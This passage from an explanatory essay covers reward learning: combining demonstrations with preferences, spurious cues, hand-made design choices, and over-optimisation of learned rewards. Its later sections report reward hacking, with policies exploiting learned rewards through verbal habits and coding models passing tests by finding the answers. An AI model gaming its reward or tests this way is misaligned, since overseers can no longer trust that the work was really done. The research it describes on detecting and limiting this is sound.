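But judging a route takes less skill than driving it, so it's more plausible to assume that the owner's stated preferences are roughly right than that their driving is. If the owner drives C but says A is better, a robot that makes this assumption can conclude that $w$ is probably above 1 and that the driving is biased. The data alone don't prove this, since the owner might instead be giving the answer that sounds more responsible.

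Calibration also seems to offer a solution, because researchers know the reward and can observe the planner directly. It works if people pursue the reward they are given and make the same mistakes when pursuing their own. Ghosal and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study in which calibration worked well, but they expect it to be difficult in other settings.

### When demonstrations and preferences conflict

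Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a woman called Alice who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say "toast" to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. Either way, at least one method of inferring her reward is confident and wrong. (Two people who want different things raise a different problem.)

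The usual rule is to multiply the likelihoods of the demonstrations and preferences to get a joint likelihood. Suppose the delivery robot's owner drives C three times, then prefers A to C in each of three independent comparisons. With both coefficients equal to 1, the robot's beliefs are as follows.

| | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the three drives alone | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
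| After the three answers alone | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| After both | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The robot is now 97% sure that $w=1$, a value that was unlikely given either source alone. An owner with $w=3$ would almost never drive C three times, and one with $w=0$ would almost never prefer A to C three times. An owner with $w=1$ probably wouldn't do either, but neither is as improbable, so $w=1$ becomes the most probable value once the sources are combined. With five drives and five answers of the same kind, the robot would be 99.7% sure.

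The posterior doesn't show how badly the most probable candidate, $w=1$, fits the data, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. If $w=1$, the probability of all six observations is 0.0012. If the drives came from $w=0$ and the answers from $w=3$, the probability would be 0.35, almost 300 times higher. A designer can check for a gap like this before trusting the combined result.

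Such confidence also stops the robot from finding its mistake. Under the combined belief, the best question about the three routes is expected to yield only about 0.02 bits of information, so a robot that weighs each question's value against the burden of asking it, as DemPref does, would probably stop asking.

Averaging the two rewards isn't a reliable solution either. The average of $w=0$ and $w=3$ is 1.5, another compromise that neither source supports. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward on each of six simulated types of feedback and averaged the predictions. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single type. On Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single type. They also tried giving more weight to predictions with less uncertainty, measuring uncertainty by how much several versions of the same reward model disagreed. This measure can't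 detect a mistake that all the versions share, because they all learn from the same misleading feedback.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose going back to a wider range of possible rewards. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with one reward vector from each source and produces a probability distribution over the true reward. They want the distribution to meet four conditions:

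- It should allow for either source being wrong about any single feature, so it should include rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other.
- It should include the trade-offs between the two.
- If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- It should give the behaviours favoured by the two sources about equal probability.

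They illustrate the second condition with flights. Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. The choices are 9 hours for \$1, 5 hours for \$2, 2 hours for \$6 and 1 hour for \$9. If a dollar and an hour matter equally, the 5-hour flight is best. If an hour matters twice as much as a dollar, the 2-hour flight is best. An assistant that considered only the two rewards suggested by Alice's statement and her past purchases would never ask her about either of these flights.

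MIRD treats each input reward as evidence about the true one, as the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does for hand-written rewards. It looks for rewards compatible with behaviour in between what the two input rewards produce, instead of just mixing their weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested it in a toy environment and found that it balanced caution and usefulness well, though no method fully achieved both. A cautious method discards information, and if both sources share a mistake, the third condition makes the robot confident in it.

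Suppose the delivery robot replaces its confident belief with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. It still takes B. But if someone blocks B, the confident robot takes C, which scores −10 if the owner's true $w$ is 3. The cautious robot takes A, which takes at most three extra minutes.

A robot often has to act before it can settle such a conflict. A household robot shouldn't have to learn how its owners want the walls painted before it bakes a cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would therefore have it choose the action $a$ that maximises

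$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max\left(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\right)\right],$$

where $Q$ measures how well the action serves the current task, $Q_r$ is the return still obtainable under a possible reward $r$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The second term is a penalty for actions that make some possible reward harder to pursue later, and $\lambda$ sets its size. The robot can start on a plan that might prove harmful, but it should pause before a step that it can't undo. The penalty averages over the robot's belief, so it gives little protection to a reward that multiplication has already almost ruled out.

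### Cues that happen to accompany the right answer

A learned reward can be wrong even if the person answers every question correctly. Suppose someone wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. A reward for redness then fits the answers as well as a reward for size, and the robot may later choose a small red box over a large blue one. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) cite Tien and colleagues (2023) for the finding that reward models often learn such spurious cues.

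More answers about the same kinds of pairs don't solve this. Demonstrations help only if they include cases where the cue and the real reason don't occur together, such as someone picking up a large blue box. If every large box in the demonstrations is also red, the combined data are as ambiguous as the preferences alone.

Hwang and colleagues, who published their method in March 2026, ask for a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each trajectory, task description and reason into a list of numbers called an embedding. If $\phi$ is the trajectory's embedding and $\theta$ the task's, the reward is $\phi^\top\theta$. The method uses the reason's embedding $\psi$ to split the trajectory into two parts:

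$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

The part $\phi_\parallel$ points in the direction of the reason, and $\phi_\perp$ contains everything else. Training applies the Bradley–Terry model to the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the preference. The stricter version adds a term that pushes the reward from $\phi_\perp$ to be equal for the two trajectories, which discourages the network from using colour.

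The researchers tested this on simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked the correct trajectory higher in the picking task, using the stricter version of ReCouPLe. The reward models in the first three rows received the positions and movements of objects as numbers, and those in the last three received camera images.

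| Input and training | Ordinary preferences | Preferences with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, original colours, two tasks | 95% | 99% |
| Numbers, swapped colours, two tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Numbers, swapped colours, four tasks | 71% | 77% |
| Images, original colours, two tasks | 87% | 98% |
| Images, swapped colours, two tasks | 17% | 71% |
| Images, swapped colours, four tasks | 53% | 96% |

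With two tasks and images, the ordinary reward model did far worse than guessing after the colours changed, so it had mostly learned colour. This problem didn't show in its 87% accuracy on the original colours. Training on four tasks also helped, even when the model was given no reasons, because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, which made colour a less reliable cue across the dataset. Designers can get some of the same protection by varying the scenes they show people.

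Not every answer needs a reason. When only a quarter of the pairs had one, accuracy on the swapped colours was still 78% in the two-task setting with numerical input. Using sixteen different wordings of the reason worked slightly better than using one.

But no person gave any of these reasons. In the cube tasks, the researchers attached the correct reason to every pair that had one, and the task description already mentioned the larger cube. In another set of tasks, a program drew the reasons from the known components of the true reward. Real people may give vague reasons or be mistaken about why they prefer something. If Alice chose toast to impress her friends but said she chose it because it is healthy, ReCouPLe would tie her reward to the wrong feature.

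## What people still specify by hand

Learning a reward function spares people from writing its formula, but they still decide what the reward depends on. The delivery robot's owner never has to say how many minutes a metre is worth, but someone decided that minutes and metres would count. The usual argument for learning a reward is that nobody then has to design one. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes learning from preferences as a way around the difficulty of designing rewards by hand. However, people still make each of the choices below.

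| Choice | What a bad choice can do |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the reward | Hide something the person cares about |
| Form of the reward function | Rule out wishes that depend on what happened earlier |
| Regularisation | Settle questions that the data leave open |
| Scale of the reward | Make training follow the reward too closely or hardly at all |
| Weights between demonstrations and preferences | Silence one of the two sources |
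| Question put to annotators | Mix several wishes into one answer |
| People who answer | Impose one person's wishes on another |
| Amount of training on the reward | Turn early gains into losses |

These choices are in addition to the assumptions about how people make mistakes.

### Inputs, penalties and scale

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has $w=1$ and a bedroom beside route B. By day, B is the best route, with a reward of −3 against −4 for A and C. At night, the noise lowers B's reward for the owner to −5, which makes it the worst. The robot's reward function includes only minutes and metres, so it still ranks B first.

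The owner chooses B 73% of the time by day and A 73% of the time at night. If the robot asks about A and B equally often by day and at night, each route wins half the comparisons, and the best fit is $w=2$, where A and B tie. With unlimited answers, the robot becomes certain that its owner minds the fragile objects twice as much as they really do. Demonstrations don't help either, because equal numbers of drives by day and at night give a $w$ of about 0.9, at which the robot always takes B. Whatever $w$ it learns, the robot can't prefer one route by day and the other at night, because its reward gives each route the same score at both times.

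A neural network needs no list of features, but someone still chooses its inputs, and a network that receives a map but no clock can't account for the time. Someone also chooses the network's form. Many reward models score one moment or one short clip at a time. Torne and colleagues built theirs to take in everything the robot has observed so far, because some judgements depend on that history, such as whether the robot moved two objects in the right order.

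Regularisation can determine what the robot does when data are scarce. If the owner has said only that A is better than C, and nothing about B, the fit keeps improving as $w$ grows, so a designer has to add a penalty such as $c\,w^2$. With $c=0.1$, the best $w$ is 1.69 and the robot takes B, but with $c=0.01$, the best $w$ is 2.38 and the robot takes A.

The scale of the reward matters when training also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Suppose the penalty weight is 1 and the reference policy takes all three routes equally often. With the true reward of an owner whose $w$ is 1, the robot takes B on 58% of trips. Doubling the reward raises this to 79% and halving it lowers it to 45%, though all three versions rank the routes identically. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) learn a separate reward for each user and rescale them all to the same mean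 and spread, so that one penalty weight can work for every user. The mean and spread depend on which recorded behaviour the researchers use to measure them.

### What annotators judge, and who they are

Setting a table well means putting the cutlery in the right place without breaking plates, pointing a knife at anyone or taking too long. A person who can only say which of two attempts is better overall has to weigh all these criteria in a single answer. Another person may weigh them differently, and the reward model then gets contradictory labels.

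Torne and colleagues let annotators name the qualities they are judging, such as speed or carefulness, and pick the better attempt on each. One network learns to score an attempt on any quality described in words, and the policy trains on the separate scores. On four real robot tasks and two simulated ones, the method beat training on overall preferences or on success labels alone by 38 percentage points. The gain may come as much from keeping the scores separate as from clearer answers. Someone now has to choose the qualities the policy will train on, or trust an automatic summary, and then decide how high a score to request for each.

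People can also want different things. Suppose one of the robot's owners has $w=0$ and another has $w=3$, and each gives half of the answers about A and C. A single reward fitted to all the answers has a $w$ of about 1.03. The robot takes B, which gives each owner a reward 1 lower than their favourite route would. If the first owner gives nine answers out of ten, $w$ falls to 0.40 and the robot takes C. The second owner's reward then drops from −5 to −10 because they gave a smaller share of the answers, even though their preferences are as strong as before.

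A separate reward for each person avoids this but may still serve some people badly. Kim and Choi point out that one reward can be harder to train a policy on than another that is equally accurate. Potential shaping, for instance, leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it much harder to find. They trained simulated robots for populations of 12 and 100 users who wanted different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. For a user who is hard to train for, their method starts from a policy already trained for an easier one. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative, and much of the gain went to users whom ordinary training had served poorly. The users were all simulated, so the study doesn't show which real people would be hard to train for.

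### How over-optimisation grows

A learned reward is most reliable near the behaviour that people judged, and training moves the policy away from that behaviour. In Atari, when the reward was frozen, new agents trained on it learned to exploit it. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Buying enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and then optimised a language model against each.

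They did this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The true reward, measured from its starting level, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

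Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to rationality. In the first formula, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the true reward initially rises, and $\beta$ determines how soon it starts to fall. The reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with samples of up to 60,000.

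Any noisy measurement would produce some of this. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of a high-scoring answer's lead is then luck, so the true reward would still rise, but half as much as the learned one. Since it actually falls, the errors must be worse than noise of this kind.

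Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped, but training on the same data four times didn't. A penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model.

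### Larger reward models, ensembles and fresh labels

Newer models also over-optimise learned rewards. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on learned rewards for counselling and story writing. The learned rewards rose throughout training, but scores on outside benchmarks rose at first and then fell from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in story writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

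More data helps less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what $M$ comparisons can achieve. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy may move at most $K$ in KL divergence. Then

$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

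where $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is the smaller term, the policy can't use everything the comparisons reveal. If the logarithm is smaller, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for learned rewards with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The theoretical limit holds however one fits the reward, so a larger network doesn't remove it. But the limit assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another's, and reward models are useful because they generalise between answers. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether larger reward models generalise better, and the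 older curves remain the more direct evidence that larger models help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adds that scaling up isn't always feasible, because reward models usually start from language models that are already expensive to train.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their mistakes cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse when they do. If each of $J$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the average score has error variance

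$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

If the correlation between judges' errors is $\rho=0.5$, averaging five judges leaves 60% of a single judge's variance, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 50%. Agreement among the judges also doesn't show that they are right, since they agree when they share a mistake.

Afrin and Shihab tested this on 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges chose one. Averaging five judges' scores led to a correct choice for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a single judge did on average. A perfect judge would have reached 37%. Four more elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average.

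Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because people judge what the policy does now. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training with a simulated labeller. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept all the old labels, but there was little further improvement after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reuse old labels, giving extra weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. This improved the reward model and the final policy, though reweighting adds no new judgements.

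The kind of label may matter as much as how recently it was collected. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. A reward model that learned only the expert's scores failed within 200 steps of every update. With the same amount of data, a reward model that also learned to reproduce the expert's written comments was much more robust, even though it was updated only every 800 steps. The story-writing model trained on it did as well as one trained directly on the expert's scores. They ran each method only once or twice.

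Training a reward model to penalise known exploits doesn't make it safe to optimise. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the 30,000 they had used to train their counselling reward model. In each new pair, the winner was a good reply with none of the bad habits they had found, and the loser had at least one. The policy trained on the new reward model over-optimised it too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%. A program built the new pairs, so fresh human judgements might have worked better.

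### Rewards that a program can check

Since 2025, developers of reasoning models have largely avoided learned rewards in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards rather than a neural reward model, citing reward hacking as one reason. Baldo and colleagues say that checkable rewards are now standard and allow much longer training, though they want to keep preference models for other tasks.

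This is strong evidence that writing a reward is sometimes better than learning one. If a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run code against tests, there is no need to estimate what a person would say. A check also has no training data for the policy to move away from, so it applies the same rule to every answer.

But the rule has to cover what matters. Coding models have passed tests by finding the answers instead of working them out, and R1-Zero mixed languages, which a check for correct solutions doesn't penalise. A check may also be too coarse. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 whenever a parcel arrives and nothing breaks. On most days all three routes earn 1, so the reward doesn't reflect the owner's preference for one of them. Torne and colleagues criticise success labels for long robot tasks for the same reason. Checks therefore work best where the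 result is nearly all that matters and a program can recognise it, which isn't the case for driving, counselling or story writing.

### Rubrics and written principles

For such tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model checks each answer against. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, instead uses a language model to produce training data, including preferences, from general written principles. In both methods, people describe what they want in ordinary language, and a trained model interprets that description in each case. People can read and edit the text, unlike a reward model's parameters, but the model that applies it can still make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit.

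Rubrics also reward only what their authors thought to write down, as Baldo and colleagues put it, a weakness they share with formulas. Ye and Benton had the simulated expert write rubrics for their story grader and revise them during training. This closed up to 35% of the gap between the untrained writer and one trained on the expert's own scores, with little improvement after the first revision. Training the grader on the expert's comments closed 80% to 100% of the gap, which suggests that the comments covered much that the rubrics left out.

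Baldo and colleagues combine the two in the other direction. They keep the learned reward and add written rules for what it gets wrong. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for a bad habit that the reward seems to favour, and may write a penalty for it. A second language model then checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties that apply},$$

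where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the learned reward. The final benchmark scores were 3.80 in counselling and 60.5 in story writing, compared with 3.37 and 54.8 without penalties. Counselling had still slipped from a peak of 3.92, so the method delays over-optimisation or weakens it without ending it. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the main counselling results, which could have favoured the method, though a second grader saw the same decline in training without penalties.

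This is close to the old practice of patching a hand-written reward whenever someone notices bad behaviour. Here, though, a language model detects the bad behaviour, and the learned reward still covers the qualities nobody has put into words.

### Preferences and values

Even a better reward function may be the wrong objective. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences represent human values poorly. A preference for one answer over another leaves out the reasons behind it, which may involve ideas such as honesty or kindness that a single number doesn't express. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be traded off on a common scale. And a theory that covers only how to satisfy preferences can't determine which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social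 role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards.

One reply is that reward learning can treat a person's stated preferences as evidence of their values, rather than as the values themselves, just as it treats a clumsy drive as evidence of where the person wants to go. Asking for reasons, or for separate judgements of speed and care, makes that evidence more informative. This answers the first complaint better than the second, because a robot that keeps separate scores for speed and care still has to take one route, and so makes some trade-off between them even if its owner never would.

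Another reply is that someone has to apply the standards, judging whether a particular answer was honest or a particular delivery careful. Comparing examples is a practical way to collect these judgements, though people can disagree about them too. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists who rated answers from language models agreed poorly, even with a shared and calibrated rubric.

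The complaint about acceptable preferences is harder to answer within reward learning. Suppose the bedroom beside route B belongs to a neighbour, and the robot's owner doesn't mind the noise. A reward that captures the owner's preferences perfectly will send the robot past the window every night. Collecting the neighbour's preferences as well would help, but someone would still have to decide how much the neighbour's sleep counts against the owner's two minutes, because that weight isn't in either person's answers.
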